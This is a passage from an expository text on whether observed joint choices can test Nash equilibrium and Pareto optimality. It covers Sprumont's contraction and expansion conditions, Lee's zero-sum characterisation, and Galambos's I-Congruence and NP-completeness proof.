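Exactly two of the eight refute equilibrium. In both, the second player chooses L each time, while the first player chooses U once and D once. If the second player chooses R in the full form, the two observations involve different comparisons, so they can't conflict. Both refutations also require strict preferences.

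Even a refutation doesn't show that the first player's preferences are inconsistent. In {U, D} × {L}, the first player knows that the second will take L, but in the full form they have to predict the second player's action. Someone who prefers D against L and U against R will choose U if they expect R. If the second player then takes L, the test correctly rejects equilibrium, although the first player chose best given their mistaken prediction. The test can also miss mistaken predictions, since the data pass whenever no player faces the same actions by the others more than once.

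Such repetition is rarer in larger games. Suppose the observer sees two profiles from the same form, each picked at random with all profiles equally likely. The two profiles refute equilibrium exactly when they differ in one player's action and agree in everyone else's. For n players with k actions each, this happens with probability n(k − 1)/kⁿ, which is one half for two players with two actions, 18% for two players with ten, and about 0.05% for five players with ten. More observations give more pairs to compare. Twenty observations of the two-player form with ten actions each give 190 pairs, so random play would almost certainly fail the test.

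If players choose from a continuous range, more observations may not help. *Testable Restrictions of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Continuous Domains* (Carvajal, 2004) studies players who each pick a number between observed limits, which may change from one observation to the next. To exclude ties, Carvajal assumes that each player's utility is strongly concave in their own action, so that it falls on both sides of a single best number. This allows some inferences that a ranking of actions alone would not. If a player picks 6 when the limits are 0 and 10, their utility must rise up to 6. If the limits then become 0 and 5 and the others act as before, the player must pick 5.

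Carvajal derives conditions that are necessary and sufficient for the data to be consistent with equilibrium in this setting, so no stricter test exists under these assumptions. Each condition applies only to pairs of observations in which every player but one takes the same action both times. Any data set therefore passes if at least two players change their numbers between every two observations. If two players draw their numbers at random from a continuous range, the probability that either ever repeats a number is zero, so the test has no power to detect random play, however many observations there are.

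An experimenter can create repetition by leaving the other players only one action each, but the resulting game forms are lines, where only one player has a decision to make. Data consisting only of lines test whether individuals choose consistently, not whether players predict each other correctly. The example with eight data sets tests more only because it includes the full form, and even there the second player has to take L.

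The analyst can also assume more about preferences. Freer and Martinelli (2018), in *A Representation Theorem for General Revealed Preference*, assume that players care only about their own money and prefer more of it. A player then ranks sums of money, or lotteries over them, rather than strategy profiles, so choices can be compared even when the opponents' actions differ. Suppose a player chooses a certain €5 over an even chance of €12 or nothing. In another game, against different actions, the same player chooses an even chance of €11 or nothing over a certain €5. Together, these choices imply that the player ranks the €11 gamble at least as high as the €12 gamble, which contradicts the preference for more money. If observed choices fail the test, the reason may be only that the added assumption is false.

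### A universal theory that no data refute

Proposition 11 applies to Pareto optimality as well as to Nash equilibrium, yet on the membership reading no data can refute Pareto optimality when there are at least two players. We can give the first player any strict ranking of the profiles and the second player the reverse ranking. Any change of profile then makes one of them worse off, so every profile of every game form is Pareto optimal. Any additional players can share either ranking.

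Demuynck (2011), in *The computational complexity of rationalizing Pareto optimal choice behavior*, proves this for group choice in general and notes that Sprumont had already given a very similar proof for game forms. The result is consistent with Proposition 11, which guarantees that any departure from the theory would show up in finite data, but not that departures are possible. A universal axiomatization separates the data that fit a theory from the data that don't, so its list of axioms can be empty when, as here, all data that meet the background requirement fit.

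A choice reveals less under Pareto optimality than under Nash equilibrium. When a player could have switched alone and did not, the observer learns that this player prefers the chosen profile. When only the whole group could have made the change, the observer learns that at least one member prefers the chosen profile, but not which one. Observed choices therefore cannot refute Pareto optimality, because two players might have opposite rankings, in which case one of them always prefers whatever the group chose. Strong Nash equilibrium can still be refuted because it also requires that no player gain by switching alone, so any data that refute Nash equilibrium refute it too.

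Carvajal proves that a finite data set can't refute Pareto optimality even when players' preferences can't be completely opposed. When he tests Pareto optimality, he requires each player's utility to be strongly concave in all the players' actions taken together, and two such utilities can't be opposed everywhere. But the data are consistent with Pareto optimality as long as one player's interests oppose everyone else's at the observed profiles. A data set that passes the Nash test therefore can't rule out that the players were cooperating.

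Outside information about preferences can make Pareto optimality refutable. Demuynck supposes that the observer knows some comparisons on which all members of the group agree, perhaps because one option contains more of every public good than another. In one of his examples, a group of two chooses a₁ over a₂, b₁ over b₂, and d₁ over d₂. The observer also knows that both members rank

- a₂ above b₁ and d₁,
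- b₂ above a₁ and d₁,
- d₂ above a₁ and b₁.

Someone in the group must prefer a₁ to a₂, and so must rank a₁ above both b₁ and d₁. Likewise, someone must rank b₁ above a₁ and d₁, and someone must rank d₁ above a₁ and b₁. Each person can rank only one of these three options above the other two, so the choices require at least three people. The choices therefore refute Pareto optimality for a group of two, but a group of three could have made them.

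### Why the exact reading falls outside the theorem

On the exact reading, no unchosen profile may be an equilibrium, so at each unchosen profile some player must prefer to switch to another available action. Galambos writes this requirement in logical notation, using a "there exists". The theory would therefore include an existence claim even if preferences were observable. Theorem 1 does not cover it, because the theorem applies only to theories that would consist of "for all" statements if preferences were observable.

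To see the problem, suppose the first player prefers U to D and D to M when the second plays L, but M to D and D to U when the second plays R. The second player prefers L if the first plays U or M, and R if the first plays D. Then the only equilibrium of {U, M, D} × {L, R} is (U, L). The pair (D, R) is not an equilibrium of that game because the first player would switch to M, but it is the only equilibrium of both {U, D} × {R} and {D} × {L, R}. All three choices therefore fit the exact reading.

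Deleting M from the record leaves the three-observation example that failed the exact reading earlier. It fails because M was the action that kept (D, R) from being an equilibrium. A "for all" statement that is true of a whole record stays true after some items are deleted, so no list of such statements about actions and preferences can express the exact reading in full.

The same difficulty doesn't arise for a single person choosing from a menu, and Chambers and colleagues use the exact reading there. If someone leaves an item unchosen, the item they chose instead is a better one, so the observer already has the example that the existence claim requires. In a game, there may be no single player who could move from the unchosen profile to the chosen one. If the players choose (U, L) and not (D, R), for example, both would have to change strategy to get from (D, R) to (U, L). Galambos notes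 that Chambers and colleagues don't explain why they use the exact reading for individual choice and the membership reading for games. A likely reason is that their theorem covers games only under the membership reading.

The exact reading is still refutable, as the three-observation example shows. Theorem 1 gives only a sufficient condition for a test to exist, so a theory that doesn't meet it may still have one. If the observer knows every action in a finite game form, "there is a better action" becomes a finite list of alternatives. For (D, R) to fail as an equilibrium of {U, D} × {L, R}, either the first player prefers (U, R) to it or the second prefers (D, L). The observer can try both possibilities and do the same for every other unchosen profile, but the combinations multiply with each profile. The quick check for cycles is then no longer enough, and Galambos proved that the general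 problem is computationally hard even with two players.

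## What must joint choices look like when every restricted game is observed?

Missing game forms cause difficulties for the exact reading. Sprumont avoids these difficulties by assuming that the observer sees the players' choices from every form that restricting their actions can produce. There are only nine such forms for {U, D} × {L, R}, but there are 1,046,529 when two players have ten actions each, because each player can be left with any of 1,023 nonempty sets of actions.

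When every restricted game is observed, the record is a joint choice function f, which assigns to each form B the set f(B) of profiles that the players choose from it. The set may contain several profiles, and *Game Theory*, a textbook chapter on such tests (Chambers and Echenique, 2016), requires at least one. The problem is to determine for which functions f the players could have preferences, the same in every form, that make f(B) exactly the set of Nash equilibria of each form B. Galambos notes that Yanovskaya's and Sprumont's solutions both need the complete record.

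### How choices from larger and smaller forms must agree

Sprumont's answer consists of two conditions. Persistence under contraction concerns what happens when players lose actions, and it has two parts. For the first part, take any form B and any smaller form B′ inside it. If the players choose a profile from B and it is still available in B′, they must choose it from B′ too:

f(B) ∩ B′ ⊆ f(B′).

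Equilibria behave this way because taking actions away never gives anyone a new reason to deviate.

The second part applies only when B is a line. If B′ still contains at least one of the profiles that the player chose from B, then everything the player chooses from B′ must also be among the choices from B:

if f(B) ∩ B′ ≠ ∅, then f(B′) ⊆ f(B).

Persistence under expansion concerns what happens when players gain actions. It uses a way of merging two forms player by player, in which each player receives every action they had in either form:

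B ∨ B′ = (B₁ ∪ B′₁) × … × (Bₙ ∪ B′ₙ).

If the players choose a profile from both B and B′, they must choose it from the merged form:

f(B) ∩ f(B′) ⊆ f(B ∨ B′).

For example, merging {U, D} × {L} with {U} × {L, R} gives {U, D} × {L, R}, which contains (D, R), an outcome in neither of the smaller games. When one person chooses from menus, a new item like this could displace the old favourite. In a game, adding (D, R) can't stop (U, L) from being a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can move from (U, L) to (D, R) alone.

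Here are two records for the 2 × 2 table, each of which violates one condition and satisfies the other:

| Game form | Record that violates contraction | Record that violates expansion |
|---|---|---|
| {U, D} × {L, R} | (U, L) | (U, L) |
| {U, D} × {L} | (D, L) | (U, L) |
| {U} × {L, R} | (U, L) | (U, L) |
| {U, D} × {R} | (U, R) | (D, R) |
| {D} × {L, R} | (D, R) | (D, R) |

In the middle column, the players choose (U, L) from the full form, but the first player switches from U to D when the second player can only choose L. The right-hand column includes the three observations that failed the exact reading earlier. In those observations, the players choose (D, R) from both lines that contain it, but not from the merged form.

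The second part of contraction can fail only if a player has three or more actions, because the lines of a 2 × 2 table are too short. Suppose that against L, the first player earns €5.00 from U, €4.90 from M and €4.80 from D, and ignores differences of ten cents or less. The player would accept either action from {U, M} and either from {M, D}, but only U from {U, D}. With all three available, the player would accept U and M. Removing U therefore makes D acceptable, even though M was acceptable before and is still available. The player's strict preferences contain no cycle, but the player's indifference isn't transitive, so no complete and transitive ranking fits these choices. Lee reports that the second part is needed only to rule out such cases. Without it, Sprumont's other conditions still guarantee preferences free of strict cycles.

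Sprumont proved that, for any finite number of players, some complete and transitive preferences rationalise f on the exact reading if and only if f satisfies both persistence under contraction and persistence under expansion.

### From lines to whole games

Showing that equilibria meet the conditions is easy. Expansion holds because any deviation in the merged form uses an action that the player already had in one of the two smaller forms, where it brought no gain. Finding preferences for a function f that meets the conditions is harder, and the proof starts with the lines.

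On a line, the problem is that of one person choosing from menus. As Lee explains, the two parts of contraction then become Amartya Sen's conditions α and β for individual choice, and expansion becomes his condition γ. By Sen's result, the player's choices from pairs give a complete and transitive ordering of the line, and the player always chooses the highest-ranked profiles available. For instance, the first player has one ordering of the profiles in column L and another of those in column R. The two columns share no profiles, so the orderings can't conflict, and placing all of column L above all of column R completes the ranking. The same works for the second player's rows.

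If the players choose a profile s from a larger form B, then by contraction they also choose s from each line through s in B. So s is at the top of each of those lines, which means that no player gains by deviating and s is an equilibrium of B.

Conversely, if s is an equilibrium of B, it is at the top of every line through it, and the players choose it from each line. Each line contains one player's full set of actions, so merging the lines one after another gives B. Expansion then requires the players to choose s from B, which completes the proof.

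The proof also shows that the complete record makes the exact reading manageable, because an unchosen profile must also go unchosen on some line, and the observer has seen the choices from every line. If each player has ten actions, there are 900 lines of two profiles, and under the theory the choices from these lines are enough to predict the choices from the other million or so game forms.

A 2 × 2 table has 1,215 possible joint choice functions, because each of its four lines (two rows and two columns) allows three choices (either profile or both) and the full form allows fifteen. Each of the 81 combinations of choices on the lines fits some preferences. Nash equilibrium then permits exactly one choice for the full form in 79 of these combinations and none in the other two. Only 79 of the 1,215 functions therefore fit Nash equilibrium, so an observer with the whole record has a demanding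 test even in the smallest game. Carvajal objects that this test requires a lot of data, since the observer must see every restricted game and all the equilibria of each.

### Games in which nothing is stable

The two combinations that leave no answer come from matching pennies. In this game each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The middle column of the table above is an example, with the second player trying to match U with L and D with R. The full form has no pure equilibrium, as in the earlier four-choice cycle, so any profile the observer records there violates contraction. The theorem therefore excludes this game, because it requires that f(B) is never empty.

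The requirement also excludes many larger games, because it applies to every restricted form. Give both players in matching pennies a third action, "stop", that each prefers whatever the other does. The game now has an equilibrium in which both stop. But the observer must also see a choice from the form without "stop", which is matching pennies and has no pure equilibrium. Such forms are common. If players rank profiles at random without ties, a 2 × 2 form has no pure equilibrium one time in eight. Two players with ten actions each have 2,025 forms of that size, of which about 253 would have no pure equilibrium on average.

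Players who fail the test for this reason are not necessarily irrational. They may be randomising, as they would in the equilibrium of matching pennies. Lee considers extending the theory to randomised play but points out that the observed profiles would then no longer reveal preferences directly.

A simpler remedy is to let f be empty where the players settle on nothing. Galambos requires a choice only from lines, which is all the proof above needs. Such data are difficult to collect, because an observer who merely watches people play will always see some profile. An experimenter could instead ask two people to name a profile that neither wants to leave, and record when they fail.

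### Can the record distinguish competition from cooperation?

Sprumont also asked whether choices can show that players are cooperating. On the membership reading, no choices can refute Pareto optimality. The exact reading is stricter, because the players must choose every Pareto-optimal profile of each form and no other. For two players who choose exactly one profile from every form, Sprumont proves that any choices that fit Nash equilibrium also fit Pareto optimality, while some choices fit Pareto optimality but not Nash equilibrium.

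The first player's favourite profile is always Pareto optimal if the second player's preferences break any ties, and the second player's favourite is always Pareto optimal if the first player's preferences do. If a form has only one Pareto-optimal profile, that profile must therefore be both players' favourite. So two cooperating players who always choose a single profile agree on what is best in every form, and behave like one person with one ranking.

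The right-hand column of the table shows how the converse fails. Both players might rank (U, L) first and (D, R) second. Acting together, they would choose (U, L) from the full form and (D, R) from the lines where (U, L) is unavailable. These choices are Pareto optimal, but they violate expansion and so don't fit Nash equilibrium. Of the 64 single-valued functions on a 2 × 2 table, 16 fit Pareto optimality and 12 fit Nash equilibrium, all of them among the 16.

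With single-valued data from two players, all choices that fit equilibrium therefore also fit cooperation, but some choices fit cooperation and contradict equilibrium. Demuynck describes the two theories as empirically indistinguishable in Sprumont's setting. This overstates the result, because four of the 16 functions fit one theory but not the other.

The result depends on both of its restrictions. If players may choose several profiles from a game, ties can make their choices consistent with Nash equilibrium but not with cooperation. Suppose the players choose both profiles from {U, D} × {L}, (D, R) from {D} × {L, R}, (U, R) from {U, D} × {R}, and (U, L) from both {U} × {L, R} and the full form. Nash equilibrium fits these choices if the first player is indifferent between U and D when the second plays L. If the players were cooperating, (D, R) would have to improve on (D, L), (U, R) on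 (D, R), and (U, L) on (U, R). An improvement helps at least one player and harms neither, so (U, L) would also improve on (D, L), and a cooperating pair would not have chosen (D, L) from {U, D} × {L}.

With three players, equilibrium choices can be inconsistent with cooperation even when they are single-valued. For example, three players in a circle each choose 0 or 1, and each prefers 1 except when the next player chooses 0 and the one after that chooses 1. This game and its restrictions, 27 games in all, each have exactly one equilibrium. But players can move from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and back to (0, 0, 1), with one player switching to a preferred action at each step. In the restricted game containing only the two profiles in a step, the later profile is the equilibrium. If the choices were cooperative, every step would therefore be an improvement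 for the group, which is impossible because the steps return to the first profile.

Echenique and Ivanov (2011), in *Implications of Pareto efficiency for two-agent (household) choice*, later developed a test for couples who may choose several options. If two options are both Pareto optimal and preferences are strict, the partners rank them in opposite ways, and the observer has to work out who prefers which. Echenique and Ivanov turn this into a graph-colouring problem and show that it is also equivalent to solving a system of quadratic equations.

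### Refuting pure conflict

Lee wanted to know whether choices alone can refute the claim that two players are in direct competition. In a zero-sum game the second player's ranking is the first player's turned upside down, so no change of profile can benefit both. The coordination choices described earlier, (U, L) and (D, R) from the full form and whichever of the two is available from each line, fit Nash equilibrium. To see whether they also fit a zero-sum game, Lee translates all of them into the first player's ranking:

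1. The choice of (U, L) from {U, D} × {L} shows that the first player prefers (U, L) to (D, L).
2. The choice of (D, R) from {D} × {L, R} shows that the second player prefers (D, R) to (D, L), so the first player prefers (D, L) to (D, R).
3. The choice of (D, R) from {U, D} × {R} shows that the first player prefers (D, R) to (U, R).
4. The choice of (U, L) from {U} × {L, R} shows that the second player prefers (U, L) to (U, R), so the first player prefers (U, R) to (U, L).

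The first player's preferences form a cycle from (U, L) through (D, L), (D, R) and (U, R) back to (U, L). Such a cycle is possible only under complete indifference, and indifferent players would have chosen all four profiles. The choices are therefore inconsistent with direct competition. For instance, laboratory subjects who chose this way could not both be trying only to earn more than the other.

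The players' choices lack interchangeability. A joint choice function is interchangeable if, whenever the players choose two profiles from a form, they also choose the profiles that combine one player's action from the first with the other's action from the second. Equilibria of zero-sum games have long been known to have this property. Lee proved that a two-player function fits Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game exactly when it satisfies contraction, expansion and interchangeability. On a 2 × 2 table, 49 of the 79 functions that fit Nash equilibrium are also interchangeable.

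The proof combines both players' choices on lines into one relation, reversing the second player's, and shows that the relation has no cycle. The shortest possible cycle goes round the corners of a 2 × 2 form. In such a cycle, the players choose each of two opposite corners from both of its lines, so by expansion they choose both corners from the 2 × 2 form. By interchangeability they also choose the other two corners, and by contraction they choose all four from the lines. But a cycle has at least one strict link, where the players choose one corner and reject its neighbour, so a cycle of four is impossible. Lee rules out longer cycles by induction. Any complete ranking that extends the relation then gives the zero-sum game.

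Transitivity matters more here than in Sprumont's theorem. Without the second part of contraction, interchangeability no longer guarantees a zero-sum game, even when the preferences need only be free of strict cycles. Lee gives a 3 × 3 example in which each player's choices, taken separately, are free of cycles. But in a zero-sum game each player's choices also reveal the other player's preferences, and the combined comparisons form a cycle of six profiles.

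When players choose only one profile from each form, interchangeability holds automatically, as there are never two profiles to combine. So any single-valued choices by two players that fit Nash equilibrium also fit a game of pure conflict. By Sprumont's result they fit a game of pure common interest as well. The prisoner's dilemma with euro payments described earlier illustrates this. Selfish players choose U and L whenever they can, and so do players with either of the other two pairs of rankings here:

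| Players' interests | First player's ranking, best to worst | Second player's ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | (U, R), (D, R), (U, L), (D, L) | (D, L), (D, R), (U, L), (U, R) |
| Fully opposed | (U, R), (U, L), (D, R), (D, L) | (D, L), (D, R), (U, L), (U, R) |
| Identical | (U, L), (U, R), (D, L), (D, R) | (U, L), (U, R), (D, L), (D, R) |

All three pairs of players make the same choices from all nine forms, but both players would gain by moving together from (U, L) to (D, R) only in the prisoner's dilemma. An outsider therefore can't identify such missed opportunities from these choices, even when every restricted game is observed.

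### The same conditions when preferences are visible

Economists have also used conditions like Sprumont's for a different purpose, which is to explain what distinguishes Nash equilibrium from other ways of solving a game. Here everyone's preferences are known, and the object of study is a solution concept, a rule that selects a set of profiles from each game. Crescenzi, in a version revised in November 2026, shows that Nash equilibrium is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

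- Independence of irrelevant strategies: a solution of a game is still a solution after players lose other actions.
- Merging consistency: a profile that solves two restricted versions of a game also solves the game that merges them.
- Joint dominance: if each player has an action that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponents do, the profile made up of those actions is a solution.
- Invariance to strictly dominated strategies: removing actions that are always worse than some other action leaves the solutions unchanged.

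The independence axiom is essentially the first part of Sprumont's contraction condition, and merging consistency is his expansion condition. The second part of contraction has no counterpart because it serves only to make preferences transitive, and Crescenzi assumes transitivity from the start.

The two dominance axioms are new because preferences are now given and the rule has to respect them. A rule that selects every profile of every game satisfies independence and merging, and so does a rule that never selects anything. The invariance axiom excludes the rule that selects everything. If a rule selects s when some player would gain by moving from s to t, then by independence it still selects s when that player has only those two actions and everyone else's actions are fixed. But the player's action in s is now strictly dominated, so removing it should not change the solutions, yet removing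 it eliminates s. Joint dominance excludes the empty rule by requiring the rule to select an equilibrium on each line through that equilibrium. Merging the lines then extends the selection to the whole game, as in Sprumont's proof. Crescenzi's rules may select nothing from some games, so matching pennies, which has no pure-strategy equilibrium, causes no difficulty.

Nash equilibrium satisfies merging consistency, but strong Nash equilibrium, which also rules out profitable joint deviations, can violate it. In one of Crescenzi's examples, both players receive 2 at (U, L), 0 at (U, R), and 1 at either (D, L) or (D, R). Neither player gains by deviating alone from (D, R), so it is a strong Nash equilibrium of both lines through it. In the full game, the players can move together to (U, L), which is in neither line, and each receive 2, so (D, R) is no longer a strong Nash equilibrium. The cooperating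 players in the right-hand column of the earlier table violated expansion for the same reason.

Bezalel Peleg and Stef Tijs used a related consistency axiom in 1996, which removes players instead of actions. If some players commit to their part of a solution and leave, the remaining part must solve the game among the other players. Converse consistency goes from these smaller games to the full game. Galambos calls these axioms very similar to the conditions of Yanovskaya and Sprumont, and a player who leaves after committing to an action is much like a player with only one action left. Crescenzi nevertheless shows that they are logically independent of the axioms about actions. For example, a rule could select the Nash equilibria of games with an even number of players and nothing from other games. This rule satisfies independence, because removing actions doesn't change the number of players,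 but it violates consistency, because removing one player leaves an odd number.

When preferences are visible, the dominance axioms also rule out behaviour that no test could detect from choices alone. If players always settle where each is doing as badly as possible given the others' actions, their choices satisfy the independence and merging conditions, because they are the equilibria of the game with everyone's preferences reversed. An observer who sees only these choices would conclude that the players were in equilibrium and wanted the opposite of what they actually want.

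## How hard is the test when only some games are observed?

Sprumont's test for the exact reading needs the players' choices from every restricted form, and no real record comes close to that. Galambos studied what happens when some forms are missing, and found that the test stays easy as long as the observer has seen the right lines. With arbitrary gaps, it becomes as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

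### When the observer has seen the lines

Galambos replaces the complete record with a closed domain. Along with each form, a closed domain contains every line obtained by fixing all players but one at a profile of that form. If two players have ten actions each, the full form, its ten rows and its ten columns are enough, apart from trivial forms with a single profile. The observer then needs 21 forms instead of more than a million.

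The condition uses the revealed preference relation in its weak form, because the exact reading allows ties. Write s V_i s′ if the players chose s from an observed form in which player i could have moved to s′ alone. Write s W_i s′ if a chain of such comparisons leads from s to s′. Galambos again uses the name I-Congruence, this time for a condition suited to the exact reading. It applies to every profile s of every observed form S:

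if s W_i (t_i, s_-i) for every player i and every action t_i open to i in S, then the players choose s from S.

In other words, if the observed choices already show that no player would gain by deviating from s, then s is an equilibrium and the players must choose it. With a single player, this condition is Richter's congruence. The three-observation example that failed the exact reading also violates I-Congruence, at (D, R).

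Galambos proves that, on a closed domain, complete and transitive preferences rationalise the choices exactly when the choices satisfy I-Congruence. Equilibrium choices satisfy it because every link in a chain reflects a real preference, and preferences are transitive. The proof of the converse goes from lines to whole games, as Sprumont's does, but uses I-Congruence in place of both of his conditions. On the lines where only player i has a decision to make, I-Congruence reduces to Richter's condition, so player i has a complete and transitive ranking that puts exactly the chosen profiles at the top of each line. If the players choose s from a form S, their choice reveals that each player ranks s at least as high as every profile that player could reach from s in S. I-Congruence then requires the players to choose s from each line of S through s as well, so s is an equilibrium of S under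 these rankings. Conversely, the players choose any equilibrium of S from each line through it. Those choices reveal that no player would gain by leaving the equilibrium, so I-Congruence requires the players to choose it from S.

A computer can check the condition in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data. Suppose again that two players have ten actions each. Every comparison stays within one of the table's 20 rows and columns, each of which has ten profiles. A standard method finds all the chains among ten items in about 10³ steps, so about 20,000 steps are enough for the whole table. The computer then looks up each profile of each observed form.

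### Four choices that fit no preferences

I-Congruence is no longer sufficient if the domain isn't closed. In Galambos's example, the first player can choose U or D and the second can choose L, M or R. The observer sees four forms:

| Game form | Profile chosen | First player's revealed preference | Second player's revealed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| {U, D} × {L, M} | (D, L) | (D, L) over (U, L) | (D, L) over (D, M) |
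| {U, D} × {M, R} | (U, R) | (U, R) over (D, R) | (U, R) over (U, M) |
| {U} × {L, M} | (U, M) | none | (U, M) over (U, L) |
| {D} × {M, R} | (D, M) | none | (D, M) over (D, R) |

Chains add only two comparisons, both for the second player: (D, L) over (D, R), and (U, R) over (U, L). For every unchosen profile, at least one player has an available deviation that the record does not rule out as profitable, so I-Congruence holds.

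Yet no preferences rationalise these choices. The first player must either find (U, M) at least as good as (D, M) or prefer (D, M). If (U, M) is at least as good, then it is an equilibrium of {U, D} × {L, M}, because the third choice shows that the second player would not gain by moving to (U, L). The players should therefore have chosen (U, M) from that form, but they did not. If (D, M) is better, then it is an equilibrium of {U, D} × {M, R}, because the fourth choice shows that the second player would not gain by moving to (D, R). The players did not choose (D, M) from that form either.

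Observing a choice from the missing line {U, D} × {M} would have revealed the problem. If the players had chosen (U, M) from it, I-Congruence would have required them to choose (U, M) from the first form, and if they had chosen (D, M), it would have required (D, M) in the second. But on the membership reading the four choices pass, because neither player's comparisons contain a cycle, and one of the two profiles is then an equilibrium that the players never played.

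### What an unchosen profile reveals

The difficulty comes from the unchosen profiles. Each of them shows only that one player or another had a better action, and these "or" statements multiply quickly. Suppose two players choose only (a₁, b₁) from the form {a₁, a₂, a₃} × {b₁, b₂, b₃}. Galambos assumes strict preferences at this point to simplify the notation, though the results also hold with ties. For (a₃, b₃) not to be an equilibrium, at least one of these statements must be true:

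- The first player prefers (a₁, b₃) to (a₃, b₃).
- The first player prefers (a₂, b₃) to (a₃, b₃).
- The second player prefers (a₃, b₁) to (a₃, b₃).
- The second player prefers (a₃, b₂) to (a₃, b₃).

The choice of (a₁, b₁) explains why the players rejected the four other profiles in its row and column. Each of the remaining four profiles has a list like this one. Picking one statement from each list gives 4⁴ = 256 possible explanations for a single choice. Ten such forms have about 10²⁴ combinations of explanations, and an explanation that works for one form may create a preference cycle when combined with the explanation for another. On a closed domain, the observer doesn't have to guess, because the choices from the lines show which player would have left each unchosen profile.

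### Turning a logic puzzle into a record of choices

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The exact test is in NP because a computer can quickly check whether a proposed set of preferences makes the chosen profiles, and no others, equilibria. Finding such preferences may take much longer.

Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but no known method of finding one is significantly faster than trying every group. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and whether P equals NP is still open. Fortnow believes that they differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.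 A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would therefore show that P = NP.

Galambos proves that the exact test is NP-complete, even with two players. He starts from 3SAT, another NP-complete problem. A 3SAT problem has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". For example, the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" holds unless x₁ and x₃ are false and x₂ is true. The problem is to determine whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause.

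The proof turns any list of clauses into a record of two players' choices. For each variable xᵢ, the first player has an action aᵢ and the second has an action bᵢ. The players also have baseline actions a₀ and b₀, and some auxiliary actions. The example clause becomes the form

{a₀, a₁, a₃, a*} × {b₀, b₂, b*},

from which the players choose only (a*, b*). The first player has an action for each variable that appears without "not", and the second has one for each variable that appears with it.

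No profile except (a*, b*) may be an equilibrium. This is easy to arrange for every profile other than (a₀, b₀). We can make a* the first player's best reply to everything except b₀, and b* the second player's best reply to everything except a₀. To prevent the same solution at (a₀, b₀), Galambos adds two lines, {a₀, a*} × {b₀} and {a₀} × {b₀, b*}, and has the players choose (a₀, b₀) from both. Neither player would then leave (a₀, b₀) for a starred action, so at least one of the following must hold:

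- The first player prefers (a₁, b₀) to (a₀, b₀), which corresponds to x₁ being true.
- The second player prefers (a₀, b₂) to (a₀, b₀), which corresponds to x₂ being false.
- The first player prefers (a₃, b₀) to (a₀, b₀), which corresponds to x₃ being true.

There are therefore preferences that explain the choice exactly when the clause is true. With several clauses, however, a variable could be true in one clause and false in another. For example, the second player might prefer (a₀, b₂) to (a₀, b₀), which makes x₂ false in this clause, while the first player prefers (a₂, b₀) to (a₀, b₀), which makes x₂ true in another.

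Galambos excludes this by adding nine forms for every variable that appears with "not". For x₂, the largest is {a₀, a₂, a′} × {b₀, b₂, b′}, from which the players choose only (a′, b′). The other eight are lines with two profiles each, and the choices from them show that no player would leave a corner of the square {a₀, a₂} × {b₀, b₂} for a′ or b′. Since the players choose no corner from the largest form, no corner can be an equilibrium of it, so at every corner some player must prefer to move to a neighbouring corner.

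The square has four corners and four sides, and each side connects a worse corner to a better one. Each corner must therefore have exactly one better neighbour, so the preferences cycle round the square, as in matching pennies. The better neighbour of (a₀, b₀) is either (a₂, b₀), which makes x₂ true, or (a₀, b₂), which makes x₂ false.

Any preferences that rationalise the whole record provide an assignment that satisfies every clause. Conversely, Galambos shows how to build preferences without cycles from any satisfying assignment. A fast version of the exact test would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

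The translation produces at most 30 game forms per clause, each with at most twelve profiles. A puzzle with a hundred clauses therefore becomes a record of at most 3,000 game forms, with one chosen profile in each. Each game is easy to analyse alone, but analysing them together is difficult because a preference that explains one choice may conflict with the explanation of another.

### Possible in principle, slow in the worst case

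The exact test is still possible despite NP-completeness, because exhaustive search works for finite data. If two players have ten actions each, only the rankings within the 20 rows and columns matter. Each row or column has 10! = 3,628,800 strict rankings, so there are about 10¹³¹ combinations. The search would finish eventually, which is all Chambers and colleagues require of an effective procedure. Their theorem on Nash equilibrium also avoids the "or" statements, because the membership reading uses no information from unchosen profiles. In his later paper, Galambos gives this as the main reason his conclusions differ from theirs.

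The membership reading remains easy to test in more complicated settings. *On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2013) tests it with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. The unknowns are the payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a margin by which the payoffs from actions that players use must exceed the payoffs from actions they don't use. The data pass exactly when the largest possible margin is above zero. The method works for restricted games, for more than two players and for players who randomise, provided the observer knows their probabilities. Analysts can also add assumptions about payoffs, such as a minimum difference between two of them. But a linear program requires all its inequalities to hold together, so it can't directly express the "or" statements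 of the exact reading.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular data sets may be much easier. Fortnow points out that even if P and NP differ, existing programs for solving logic puzzles may work well on the problems people care about. An analyst could use such a program by reversing Galambos's translation. With two players and ten actions each, the resulting formula has 900 true-or-false variables, one for each pair of profiles in the same row or column. It has 4,800 clauses to exclude cycles, plus clauses that encode the observed choices. Solvers often handle larger formulas, but they aren't guaranteed to finish quickly on every data set.

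A refutation may also be hard to communicate. Preferences that fit the data are a short proof that the data pass the exact test. When the data fail on a closed domain, a violation of I-Congruence is an equally short proof that they fail. With arbitrary gaps, a critic may only be able to offer a long list of explanations that all failed. If every failure had a short proof, then every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have one too, which most computer scientists doubt. Under the short-proof standard of *Tractable Falsifiability*, the exact reading of Nash equilibrium is therefore probably not falsifiable in general.

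### Why no condition like the strong axiom covers every case

Galambos shows that the slowness of the test is connected to the lack of an elegant condition. The argument uses descriptive complexity theory, which classifies properties by the logical language needed to state them. In first-order logic, "for all" and "there is" can refer only to items such as profiles and game forms. In second-order logic, they can also refer to relations among those items, as in "there are preferences that make these profiles the equilibria". Ronald Fagin proved in 1973 that the problems in NP are exactly those we can state by claiming that certain relations exist and then describing them in first-order logic.

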